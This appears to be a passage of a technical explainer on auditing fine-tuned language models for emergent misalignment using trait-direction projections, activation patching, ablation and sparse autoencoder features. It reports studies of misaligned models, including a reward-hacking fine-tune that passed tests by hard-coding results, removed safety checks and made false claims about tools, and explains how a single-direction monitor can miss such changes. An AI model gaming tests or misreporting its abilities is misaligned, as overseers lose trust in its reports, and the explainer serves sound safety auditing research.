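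This floor is usually too low, because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions. In UniAR, a model that produces both text and images, random pairs of text activations in the middle layers had an average cosine of 0.75, according to the paper on cross-modal steering. When activations share a few dominant directions, a shift and a trait direction can overlap for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore uses random directions with the same covariance as real activations. Drake and Eberstadt rescaled their activations to reduce this effect, a step known as whitening.

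*SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter comparisons. One draws random directions from within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. The other takes the pairs of examples that produced the real direction and randomly reverses some of their differences before averaging them. The resulting direction comes from the same examples and method but mostly loses the link with the trait. It can still overlap with the real direction by chance, so the auditor should report the overlap.

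None of these comparisons shows how much two training runs on the same data differ. To measure this, Kaplan trained a model twice with different random seeds and used the difference as the noise floor. More seeds give a better estimate. Drake and Eberstadt trained rank-32 LoRA models with five seeds each on insecure and secure code. When they started from the instruct model, the version trained to follow instructions, insecure code gave a mean projection of 7.9 with a spread of 1.2 between seeds, and secure code gave a mean of 0.4 with the same spread.

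If these spreads are standard deviations and the results are roughly normal, the projection for a sixth model trained on secure code would have a 95% chance of falling between about −3 and 4. An auditor working with that model, rank and set of layers could call a projection in this range flat, but she would need to check the range before using it with a different model, rank or set of layers.

The secure-code runs are also a matched benign fine-tune, the most useful reference because it includes the movement that any similar training would cause. Nghiem and colleagues tested such a reference using advice about extreme sports, training one version of each of four models on dangerous answers and another on harmless answers to the same prompts. Only the dangerous answers led to broad misalignment, at rates of 7% to 26%, compared with less than 0.5% for the harmless ones. But in Llama and Qwen,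 the harmless training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far across seven trait directions as the dangerous training did. If the harmless versions had been compared only with the original model, they would have seemed to change a great deal.

A benign reference can also reveal movement behind a projection of zero. As described earlier, full fine-tuning on secure code moved the 32-billion-parameter model *against* the misalignment direction, with an average cosine of −0.065. The four seeds had a spread of only 0.011. Suppose the auditor fully fine-tuned the same model on a different harmful dataset and found a cosine of zero. Relative to the original model, the projection would be flat. Relative to the benign runs, it would have moved towards misalignment by about six times the spread between seeds. She should therefore also report the difference between the harmful and benign fine-tunes:

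$$p_{\text{excess}} = (\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}^{\text{benign}})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

The reference has to use the same training method as the model being checked. Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor to predict misalignment from the seven trait projections of LoRA models, then applied it unchanged to full fine-tunes. It missed about 22% of the checkpoints with a misaligned rate above 6%, though it still ranked checkpoints well. Movement along the trait directions built up over roughly 60 training steps under LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning.

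A result within the noise floor means that the measurement detected no change, but the auditor needs an upper limit to show that any change was small. For behavioural scores, Kaplan uses an equivalence bound, which is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The same method works for a projection. Suppose the excess projection is 1.0 with a standard error of 1.5. The 90% interval runs from about −1.5 to 3.5, so the equivalence bound is ±3.5. Insecure code moved the rank-32 models by an average of 7.9, so this result would not rule out a shift 44% as large.

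Such a measurement would also be too imprecise to detect a moderate change reliably. By Kaplan's rule, the smallest change with an 80% chance of detection is 2.8 standard errors, or 4.2 here. Using more prompts would reduce the error from sampling prompts, but only more training runs would reduce the error from variation between seeds.

In tests by Nghiem and colleagues, a single "evil" direction rarely missed a misaligned model, and false alarms were more common. For comparison with their own monitor, they built this direction as a persona vector, using Chen and colleagues' method, and fitted a separate model to predict the misaligned rate from the projection. Of the 468 checkpoints they tested from LoRA training, 217 had a misaligned rate above 6%. The predictor missed eight of these and wrongly flagged 64 of the other 251.

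The full set of seven traits missed four checkpoints and raised only five false alarms. It could separate models that looked alike on a single scale. For example, two Llama models had moved almost equally far along the main axis of change, a weighted combination of the seven traits, but the one trained on insecure code had a misaligned rate of 4.0% and the one trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%. Neither projection was flat, but the example shows that models can move almost equally far along one direction and still behave very differently.

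### Reading the Qwen2.5-32B results

Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of training methods shows how to interpret small cosines. The table below adds two calculations to their results for insecure code. The first is the squared cosine, which is the share of the squared shift that lies along the misalignment direction. The second compares this share with 1/5,120, the average for a random direction.

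| Training method | Cosine | Share of squared shift | Multiple of random average | Misaligned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 2.9% | 148 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 1.2% | 62 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 0.25% | 13 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 1.0% | 51 | 0.3% |

At rank 1, only about 3% of the squared shift lay along the direction, yet one in ten answers was misaligned. A small share can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour. The projection was not flat, since a random direction would average only about 0.02%. The share also can't show how much of the behaviour the direction causes, because it measures only distance.

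Much of the remaining shift had little to do with misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also measured the direction from the base model, which has not had instruction training, to the instruct model. At rank 32, the insecure-code model's shift had a cosine of −0.75 with this direction, which means it had moved back towards the base model. This movement accounts for 56% of the shift's squared length. The secure-code model's shift had a similar cosine, −0.775, and the two shifts were almost equally long, at roughly 78 and 80. But the projections along the misalignment direction were 8.8 for insecure code and 0.1 for secure code. The two models therefore shared the largest part of the change and differed by a much smaller amount along the misalignment direction.

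Raw projections can mislead when the shifts differ in length. Rank-1 and full fine-tuning gave projections of similar size but opposite sign, +15.1 and −16.1, from shifts that were 88 and 154 units long. Relative to its length, the rank-1 shift therefore moved further along the trait direction than the full fine-tuning shift moved against it.

A cosine can also be small when a model has moved far along the direction. If a model moved 15 units along the direction as part of a shift 600 units long, its cosine would be only 0.025, which is within the usual range for random directions, yet it would have moved as far towards misalignment as the rank-1 model. The projection and the cosine can also rank real models differently. At rank 32, training the instruct model on insecure code gave a raw projection of 8.8 and a cosine of 0.11, while training the base model gave a smaller projection, 8.1,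 but a larger cosine, 0.15. An auditor should report the projection, the cosine and the length of the shift.

The projection is also easier to interpret when compared with a change whose meaning is known. The trait direction is defined by two group means, and dividing *p* by the distance between them gives the fraction of that distance the fine-tuned model has moved, provided both measurements use the same layer and tokens. Kaplan instead reports each internal shift as a percentage of the shift after training on entirely harmful data. To compare models, Nghiem and colleagues divide by the length of the original model's average activation, because this length varied about 80-fold across the models they studied.

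Projection and behaviour broadly agree across these models. The rank-64 model comes closest to a flat projection. If its shift was about as long as the rank-32 model's, its cosine of 0.05 corresponds to a projection of about 4, at the edge of the range estimated from the secure-code runs. Its misaligned rate was also low, at 1.3%. None of these models combines a large change in behaviour with a flat projection, so the experiment is not an example of the auditor's problem.

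The increase in code answers at higher ranks does not fully explain why those models seemed better behaved. The share of prose answers fell from about 80% at rank 1 to 12% at rank 64, but the misaligned share of coherent prose also fell, from 15.8% to 10.9% at rank 8, 6.6% at rank 32 and 3.1% at rank 64. The rank 64 figure is imprecise because 12% of 800 answers is fewer than 100, but the decline was already clear at rank 32.

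The evidence for the overall pattern is uneven. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the contrast between rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning with several seeds, and the sign of each method's projection did not change between seeds. The values for ranks 1 and 64 each come from a single training run. The pattern may also be specific to this model, because LoRA models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank. Full fine-tuning is not safe in general, since it also produced the misaligned medical model described earlier. Nadaf cites the comparison of training methods but did not repeat it.

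The direction came partly from LoRA models in the same comparison, which, as described earlier, also weakens the evidence from the positive cosines. The secure-code and full fine-tuning runs did not contribute to the direction, so their results are more independent.

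## What a flat projection leaves open: a worked example

Suppose both measurements pass these checks. The model gives misaligned answers far more often than before, but its projection stays within the range that harmless fine-tuning produces. Several changes inside the model could explain this, and no single test distinguishes all of them. A toy model whose activations have three entries can illustrate them.

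### Splitting the change in behaviour

Let **h** be the activation at the layer the auditor measures, and let *g* be the readout, the computation by which later layers turn that activation into output. Here the output is a single number, such as the log-odds of a misaligned answer. Fine-tuning can change the activation to **h**′, the readout to *g*′, or both. Adding and subtracting *g*(**h**′) splits the total change in two:

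$$g'(\mathbf{h}') - g(\mathbf{h}) = \big[g(\mathbf{h}') - g(\mathbf{h})\big] + \big[g'(\mathbf{h}') - g(\mathbf{h}')\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new activation on the original later layers. The second is the effect of replacing those layers while keeping the new activation.

For a small shift, the first bracket is roughly the shift multiplied by the gradient ∇*g*, which measures how strongly the output responds to each entry of the activation. Writing the shift as a projection *p* plus an off-direction change gives

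$$g(\mathbf{h}') - g(\mathbf{h}) \approx p\,(\nabla g\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}) + \nabla g\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}^{\perp}$$

A flat projection removes only the first term on the right. It does not limit the other term, which grows with the off-direction change and the readout's sensitivity to it, and which is sure to be zero only if the later layers depend on nothing but the trait direction. It also does not limit the bracket for the new readout, which can be large even if the activation has not moved at all.

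A large off-direction change does not prove that behaviour changed, either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that a readout usually has a null space, a set of directions along which the activation can move without affecting the output, at least to a first approximation. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits and compared the results. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model, which they count as negligible. This gives the auditor little reassurance, because the added vectors had a length of one, while Drake and Eberstadt measured shifts of 78 to 154 units in a larger model. The added vectors were also random, whereas training tends to produce changes that affect the output.

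### Four fine-tunes with the same misaligned rate

In the toy model, the trait direction is **v** = (1, 0, 0), so the projection is simply the change in the first entry. The misaligned rate is

$$\text{rate} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} - 6), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector **w** holds the weight that the later layers give to each entry of **h**, and **w**·**h** − 6 is the log-odds of a misaligned answer. The original model has **h** = (1, 0, 0) and **w** = (2, 1.5, 0), so its log-odds are −4 and it gives misaligned answers 1.8% of the time. Each of the four fine-tunes below raises the log-odds to 0 and the rate of misaligned answers to 50%.

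| Fine-tune | **h** | **w** | Projection | Length of off-direction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: moves along **v** | (3, 0, 0) | (2, 1.5, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| B: uses another feature | (1, 2.67, 0) | (2, 1.5, 0) | 0 | 2.67 |
| C: rotates the representation | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 1.5, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| D: changes the readout | (1, 0, 0) | (6, 1.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A trait direction is meant to catch changes like fine-tune A. B leaves the first entry unchanged and increases the second, which already raised the misaligned rate in the original model. C moves the trait to the third entry, and its later layers respond to that entry instead of the first. D leaves the activation unchanged, but its later layers give the trait direction three times as much weight.

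Only A moves the projection. Measuring the whole activation shift would distinguish D, which has no shift, but B and C would still look very similar.

D can arise by construction when a developer trains only the later layers and the auditor measures an earlier one on fixed text, because the activation there can't change. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that such training still taught models unsafe behaviour effectively within the training domain, though less of that behaviour spread to other domains.

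### Two-way activation patching

The auditor can find out which change occurred by swapping activations between the two models. She runs both on the same text, records one model's activations at a chosen layer, and writes them over the other's before its later layers run. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls this cross-model activation patching. Activation patching more commonly uses a single model and two different inputs.

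If she patches every token position, she gets a hybrid with one model's early layers and the other's late layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, built such hybrids from base models and their fine-tuned versions. The late layers recomputed everything from the patched activations. As a check, Zhou patched each model's own activations back into it, which reproduced its outputs exactly.

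The table shows what the auditor would find in the toy model. In the last two rows, only the **v** component of the fine-tuned model's activation is changed.

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no intervention | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Original activations in the fine-tuned readout | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned activations in the original readout | 50% | 50% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
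| **v** component set to zero | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 0.2% |
| **v** component set to its original value | 1.8% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Putting the fine-tuned activations into the original model tests whether they are *sufficient* for the behaviour. They are sufficient in A and B but not in C or D. Putting the original activations into the fine-tuned model tests whether the fine-tuned ones are *necessary*. The behaviour disappears in A, B and C but persists in D.

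*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that these two directions are not symmetric. C illustrates this because it works like an AND gate, needing both the new activation and the new readout. An auditor who only put fine-tuned activations into the original model would get 1.8% for both C and D, and might wrongly conclude that the activations in C had not changed in any way that mattered. Even with a positive result, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a sufficient component "the" mechanism, since other components may be sufficient too.

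A fine-tune can also work like an OR gate. Combining B's activation with D's readout gives a rate of 98%, and undoing only one of these changes still leaves a rate of 50%.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) found all of these patterns in real fine-tunes. They swapped KV caches, the stored keys and values through which earlier tokens influence later ones, between fine-tuned and unmodified models. One Qwen2.5-7B model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, had a misaligned rate of 7.2%, compared with 0.0% for the unmodified model. Giving the unmodified model the fine-tuned model's cache for the whole text raised its rate to 4.8%. Giving misaligned models the unmodified model's cache removed most of their misalignment.

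Loos and Eberle's result depended on which tokens they included. When they left out the last token of the prompt, misalignment in the Qwen models needed both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights, as in C. They did not measure a trait direction, so their experiment can't show whether the altered cache would have changed the projection onto one.

### When both parts change together

In C, the size of each part of the decomposition depends on the order of the changes, and either order gives a correct calculation. In log-odds, the first bracket of the identity is 0 and the second is 4, which attributes the whole change to the readout. If the auditor changes the readout first, the readout contributes −2 and the activation contributes 6.

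Economists have the same difficulty when they split a wage gap between two groups into differences in the workers' characteristics and differences in how pay depends on them. The standard tool is the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, and *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes a version with a third part for the interaction. For the toy model it reads

$$\mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{h} + \Delta\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + \Delta\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{h}$$

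The parts are 4, 0 and 0 for both A and B, and 0, 4 and 0 for D. For C they are 0, −2 and 6, so the interaction of 6 is larger than the total increase of 4. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such an effect to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it makes no sense to credit the drink to whichever was added last.

Zhou measured this interaction in real models by running all four combinations of early and late layers from the base and fine-tuned models. The measure was the logit difference between the fine-tuned model's next token and the base model's, at the first point where the two models disagreed. With OpenMath2, a mathematics fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned late layers raised this difference on mathematics prompts by 3.43 after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after the fine-tuned early layers. The interaction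 was close to zero, as in D. Across five instruction-tuned models, the average increases were 0.76 and 2.44, so most of the effect depended on the early and late layers having changed together.

A controlled experiment by Zhou supports the toy model's premise that fine-tunes with the same output can work differently internally. Two sets of models learned identical responses, but ordinary instructions specified the output format for one set and meaningless codes specified it for the other. The codes increased the interaction by 5.56 logits in a Qwen model and 4.18 in a Llama model. All of these results concern single tokens, and none of the tasks involved a character trait.

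### What ablation adds

Deleting the **v** component cuts the misaligned rate to 0.2% in both A and D, although the projection did not change in D. **Ablating a direction can therefore remove a behaviour even when fine-tuning did not move the activations along it.** The change in projection measures how far the activation moved along **v**, while ablation shows how much the output depends on the component that is there now. In D, that component was there from the start, and fine-tuning made the later layers more sensitive to it.

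Resetting the **v** component to its original value undoes only the movement along **v**. It brings A down to 1.8% and has no effect in the other three, where there is no such movement. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer replacement values from a comparison run to zeros because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

Ablation can also exaggerate the importance of **v**. In B, ablating **v** cuts the rate from 50% to 12%, which makes **v** look responsible for most of the behaviour. But the log-odds fall by 2, the same as when the auditor ablates **v** in the original model and the rate goes from 1.8% to 0.2%, so the contribution of **v** has not changed. The fall is 6 in A and D, and zero in C. The auditor should therefore ablate **v** in both models and compare the falls in log-odds.

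Ablating the misalignment direction in Drake and Eberstadt's medical model roughly halved the misaligned rate, a fall of about 0.9 in log-odds, while ablating a random direction had no such effect, as Nadaf notes. This is good evidence that the model used the direction, but on its own it doesn't show whether training moved the activations along that direction, made the later layers more sensitive to it, or added something else to a contribution that was already there.

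If ablation and two-way patching both point to another feature, the auditor can look for it by patching selected directions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) did this for a fine-tune that improved accuracy on a task. Copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates in one known set of planes into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying its coordinates along the main directions in which the two models differed raised accuracy to 73.0%.

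### Where real models depart from the example

Real fine-tunes probably mix these mechanisms, which makes percentages hard to interpret. Suppose a fine-tune makes half of B's change and half of D's, with **h** = (1, 1.33, 0) and **w** = (4, 1.5, 0). The rate is again 50%, but either change alone gives only 12%. Each alone seems to explain 10 points of the 48-point rise, and the remaining 28 look like an interaction. In log-odds, each change contributes 2 of the total rise of 4, so there is no interaction. The 28 points come entirely from the curve of σ.

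This is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend differences in logits or log-probabilities for patching experiments. The log-probability margin described earlier would be a better outcome measure for the auditor than the misaligned rate.

The later layers of a real model are also nonlinear, so one feature can change the effect of another. Suppose the log-odds were 2*h*₁(1 + *h*₂) − 6, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the first two entries of the activation. The original activation would still give 1.8%. Raising *h*₂ from 0 to 2 would give 50%, although the projection would stay flat and the readout would not change. Ablating **v** would then cut the rate to 0.2%, just as in D. But putting the fine-tuned activations into the original model would give 50%, correctly showing that the change is in the activations. An auditor who relied on ablation alone would mistakenly look for a change in the later layers.

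A real model also has dozens of layers, and the auditor's choice of where to measure sets the boundary between activation and readout. A result like D at one layer can therefore become a result like A, B or C at a later one.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) saw this kind of shift in a change's location when patching between a base model, OLMo 2, and its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning had made the model much better at judging negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement's tokens into the base model transferred 22% of the improvement at layer 10, 82% at layer 12 and none from layer 20 onwards, by which point the later tokens carried it. Someone who patched only layer 20 would have wrongly concluded that the model's representation of the statement played no part.

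*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar dependence for emergent misalignment. The researchers penalised certain features at layer 20 during training, but misalignment returned at a rate of about 32%. Patching the original model's activations into the prompt tokens reduced misalignment more at layers before 20 than at layer 20 or later, possibly because newly generated tokens attend to the prompt at every layer, and a patch at layer 20 doesn't change the information they get from earlier layers.

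Finally, a hybrid gives one model's later layers activations that they did not receive in training. Laubrock found that some hybrids scored outside the range between their two parent models. The task was to tell AI-written textbook summaries from human ones. On the sensitivity score used, 0 is chance and a negative value means the model ranked the two kinds in the wrong order. The base version of Apertus, another open model, scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight fine-tuned layers and the remaining base layers scored −0.50, and it gave less probability to the two permitted answers than either parent did.

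A hybrid whose rate falls outside the range of its two parent models is not necessarily broken. In C, passing the original activations through the fine-tuned readout gives 0.2%, which is below both models' rates, because the new readout no longer responds to **v**. In a real model it is harder to tell a genuine interaction from damage. Laubrock repeated the procedure on a judgement that fine-tuning had hardly changed, and almost all the hybrids stayed within their parents' range. This is some evidence that the procedure does not generally damage the hybrids, though the models were well above chance on that judgement and so harder to disturb.

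Patching a single direction can also mislead. Suppose the auditor takes C's activation, (1, 0, 3), and copies only its component along (0, 1, 1) into the original model. The activation becomes (1, 1.5, 1.5), and the misaligned rate rises from 1.8% to 15%, even though copying the whole activation has no effect. This happens because the chosen direction mixes the third entry, which differs between the models but doesn't affect the original readout, with the second, which affects the readout but doesn't differ. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion, and a partial patch that has more effect than the full one is a warning sign of it.

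*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that trigger computations the model would not otherwise use. A patched activation can look normal and still trigger such computations. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four language models, then looked for interventions that succeeded only because of these pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance from natural activations was worse than chance at identifying such interventions in all four models.

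It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In Liu and Chen's main test, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on unusual activity in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, but only among interventions they had optimised while excluding the directions most likely to matter. They patched between prompts within one model, so these rates may not hold for patching between two models.

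The auditor should also read a hybrid's answers before she counts the misaligned ones. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), replacing the cache at every layer brought a model's activations closer to the target persona's than replacing it only at layers 9 to 20 did, but it also made the text more repetitive. Only the replacement at layers 9 to 20 transferred the persona's characteristic wording while keeping the vocabulary as varied as before.

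## Behaviour changed through other features

Two-way patching may show that the fine-tuned activations are enough to make the original model misbehave, but that resetting the trait component has no effect. This happened with fine-tune B in the toy model, where a second feature raised the misaligned rate. The toy model had only two other entries to check, but a real activation has thousands, so the auditor needs a way to find the directions that cause the misbehaviour.

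### Ranking features and steering with them

A sparse autoencoder can supply the candidates. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. It describes each activation with 64 active features. Each feature *j* has a strength *a*ⱼ, which varies from token to token, and a fixed direction **d**ⱼ. Their comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning has four steps:

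1. Run both models on prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, and calculate the average strength of every feature in each model.
2. Rank the features by how much their average strength rose.
3. Steer with the features at the top of the ranking. A relevant feature should cause misbehaviour when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the fine-tuned one.
4. Read the texts on which the relevant features are most active, to work out what they represent.

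For the first step, Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and averaged feature activations over all tokens outside the system message. They ranked features by their average rise across nine misaligned models, then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. The added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation at that layer. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

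Each feature's number is its rank by how much it rose. Feature #10 steered most strongly, and none of the nine features ranked above it was among the final ten. The ranking therefore narrowed the search but could not show which features affected behaviour.

| Feature | Texts on which it is most active | Rank using training data only |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Toxic speech by immoral characters | 58 |
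| #89, sarcastic advice | Satire recommending reckless schemes | 73 |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech | 45 |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 47 |
| #340, "what not to do" | The opposite of common sense | 795 |
| #274, conflict in fiction | Fan fiction | below 1,000 |
| #401, miscellaneous narration | Prose of mixed genres | 573 |
| #249, understatement | Events played down in stories | 322 |
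| #269, scathing review | Hostile reviews | 316 |
| #573, first-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | below 1,000 |

The last column comes from a second ranking, which used 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. The four features that steered most strongly were all in the top 100 of this ranking. An auditor who does not yet know which prompts bring out the misbehaviour could start from the training data, but would still need such prompts to test the features by steering.

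### The toxic persona and the sarcasm features

Wang and colleagues call #10 a persona feature because it responds to a type of character more than to a topic. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from people such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chat data it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wang and colleagues used the feature to steer GPT-4o and asked the model to design a religion, its answer included ritual sacrifice and control over followers' lives.

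The change in this one feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones across the synthetic datasets they compared. Steering the original model with the feature also made the incorrect advice in the training data more probable, which lowered the training loss on every such dataset. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours strengthening the feature. The auditor could run the same test on her trait direction. If steering along it does not lower the loss on her fine-tuning data but steering with some other feature does, that other feature is a good candidate for the cause of the changed behaviour.

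OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the toxic persona almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Other features may have caused the legal model's remaining misalignment. Alternatively, the limit on how incoherent the model could become may have kept the steering too weak to remove it.

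The ten features also cause different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods. The sarcasm and satire feature, #31, increased factual errors. Monitoring a direction that matched the toxic persona exactly could therefore miss a fine-tune that made a model less truthful by strengthening #31.

Different fine-tuning datasets strengthened different features. Obviously wrong advice tended to raise #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice tended to raise #249, the understatement feature. Insecure code had the most distinctive pattern. The models' behaviour differed in a similar way. Those trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, and steering with #55 produced such answers more readily than steering with any other feature. Wang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They had only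 one training run per dataset for the comparison between #55 and absurd answers, and no model's mixture of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

### How a feature can leave the projection flat

The activation shift is the sum of the changes in all the features, plus whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Projecting both sides onto the trait direction gives

$$p = \sum_j \Delta\bar a_j\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}) + \Delta\bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

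where Δ*ā*ⱼ is the change in the average strength of feature *j* and the last term is the change in the reconstruction error. Each feature moves the projection only as far as its own direction overlaps with **v̂**. If **d**ⱼ has length one and a cosine of 0.05 with the trait direction, raising the feature by 20 units adds only 1 to the projection. Drake and Eberstadt found a spread of 1.2 between training seeds in their rank-32 models, so a change of this size would be lost in the noise.

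Features' contributions to the projection can also cancel out. If two features each rise by 20 units and their cosines with the trait direction are 0.2 and −0.2, they add 4 and −4 to the projection, but both could still increase misbehaviour.

It is harder to say how often this happens with a real "evil" direction. The ten features' directions are more similar to one another than those of random features, so a vector that overlaps with the toxic persona probably overlaps a little with sarcasm too. Wang and colleagues did not build an "evil" vector or project their models onto one. Activation of the toxic persona feature also rose in all their emergently misaligned models, so none of them is an example of broad misalignment without a change in that feature.

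Their experiment on reward hacking comes closer to separating the two. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that passed tests by altering them, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it more often removed safety checks, invented facts, and confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have.

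When they compared features again, they found that a deception feature was the second-best at producing the false claims about tools. Steering with the toxic persona feature did not increase these claims, even though that feature had become more active in the reward-hacking model than in its baseline. Tracking it would have given the auditor a useful warning, but suppressing it might not have fixed the behaviour.

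In one case from the same paper, judged misalignment rose while the toxic persona barely changed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, including mathematics answers and code. Within 5 to 10 training steps, some models had moderate to high misalignment scores. But harmless datasets raised the score almost as much as flawed ones did, and the models also became incoherent. One model, trained on ordinary Python functions, gave sensible advice about a neighbour who kept walking on the user's lawn, then suggested urinating on it every morning "to assert dominance". Among models with no more than 5% incoherent answers, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned.

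Here the flat feature was probably a better indicator than the judge's score, because the judge had counted odd or half-coherent answers as malicious. When GPT-4o minimally edited the human-written answers before training, both incoherence and misalignment fell. An auditor who finds a similar combination should return to the behavioural checks before looking for a hidden feature.

A version of GPT-4o trained without safety data is harder to dismiss. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless human data or on reward hacking raised this rate to as much as three times that level, and the answers stayed coherent. Most of the new misbehaviour was of the same few kinds as before, such as reckless advice about everyday problems. The paper's general description of models trained on human data suggests that the toxic persona feature also stayed nearly flat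 in these ones. If so, this case is close to the auditor's problem. Wang and colleagues did not investigate which features caused the increase.

### Helpful features that become weaker

A model can also misbehave more because features that restrained it have weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies the same method to the 1,000 features whose strength fell most after training on bad advice. Several of them responded to explanations, practical advice or the start of an answer. Adding them back to the misaligned models improved the models' behaviour.

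The feature that best restored good behaviour was also the one whose activation had fallen most. OpenAI calls it the assistant persona. It is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn and on instructional web pages whose tone resembles ChatGPT's. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Every other feature that restored good behaviour also increased incoherence.

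An "evil" direction might miss the loss of a feature that makes misaligned answers less likely, such as the assistant persona. Suppose the second entry in the toy model were such a feature, with a weight of −1.5. If fine-tuning lowered that entry by 2.67, the log-odds would rise by 4, as in fine-tune B, and the projection would stay at zero. A real trait direction might do better, because it is the difference between answers that show a trait and answers that suppress it. If the answers that suppress the trait activate the assistant persona more strongly, the direction will include some of that persona with a negative sign.

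The toy model is too simple because it doesn't distinguish features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. OpenAI draws this distinction because adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced it, whereas subtracting many of the most effective assistant features from the original model caused little misalignment. Losing a protective feature may matter only when something else is pushing the model towards harmful answers. An auditor who only subtracts the feature from the original model could therefore wrongly dismiss it, and should also test whether restoring it in the fine-tuned model improves behaviour.

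### A flat projection at one layer and movement later

Wang and colleagues examined only one middle layer, and a change that looks unrelated to a trait at the layer where training introduces it can still have trait-like effects in later layers. The clearest example comes from experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Researchers fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice and built a misalignment direction at each layer from the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction at a middle layer of the original chat model made up to half of its answers misaligned.

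They also made the model misaligned with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter at layer 24. Such an adapter can only add multiples of one vector to the residual stream, so it works like steering with a strength that depends on the token. That vector had a cosine similarity of just 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer.

In 5,120 dimensions, a cosine of 0.04 is nearly three standard deviations from zero, so the overlap is probably real. But the trait direction accounts for only 0.16% of the vector's squared length. On fixed text, nothing before layer 24 has changed, so the activation shift immediately after the adapter must point along the same vector. If that shift were 50 units long, its projection onto the trait direction would be 2 units.

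One explanation is that the adapter's vector and the misalignment direction share a small part that affects misalignment, while much of the rest of both is irrelevant. To test this, the researchers removed the misalignment direction from the adapter's vector. Misalignment fell by 30%, a large effect for such a small component. The remaining 70% did not depend on the adapter writing along that direction.

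The later layers may also turn the two vectors into similar changes. When the researchers steered the chat model with each vector separately and recorded the changes in later layers, the cosine between those changes reached 0.42, well above the level for random vectors. This suggests that a projection could be flat at layer 24 and rise later. The evidence is indirect because the researchers compared two steered versions of the chat model and did not measure the fine-tuned model's projection at each layer.

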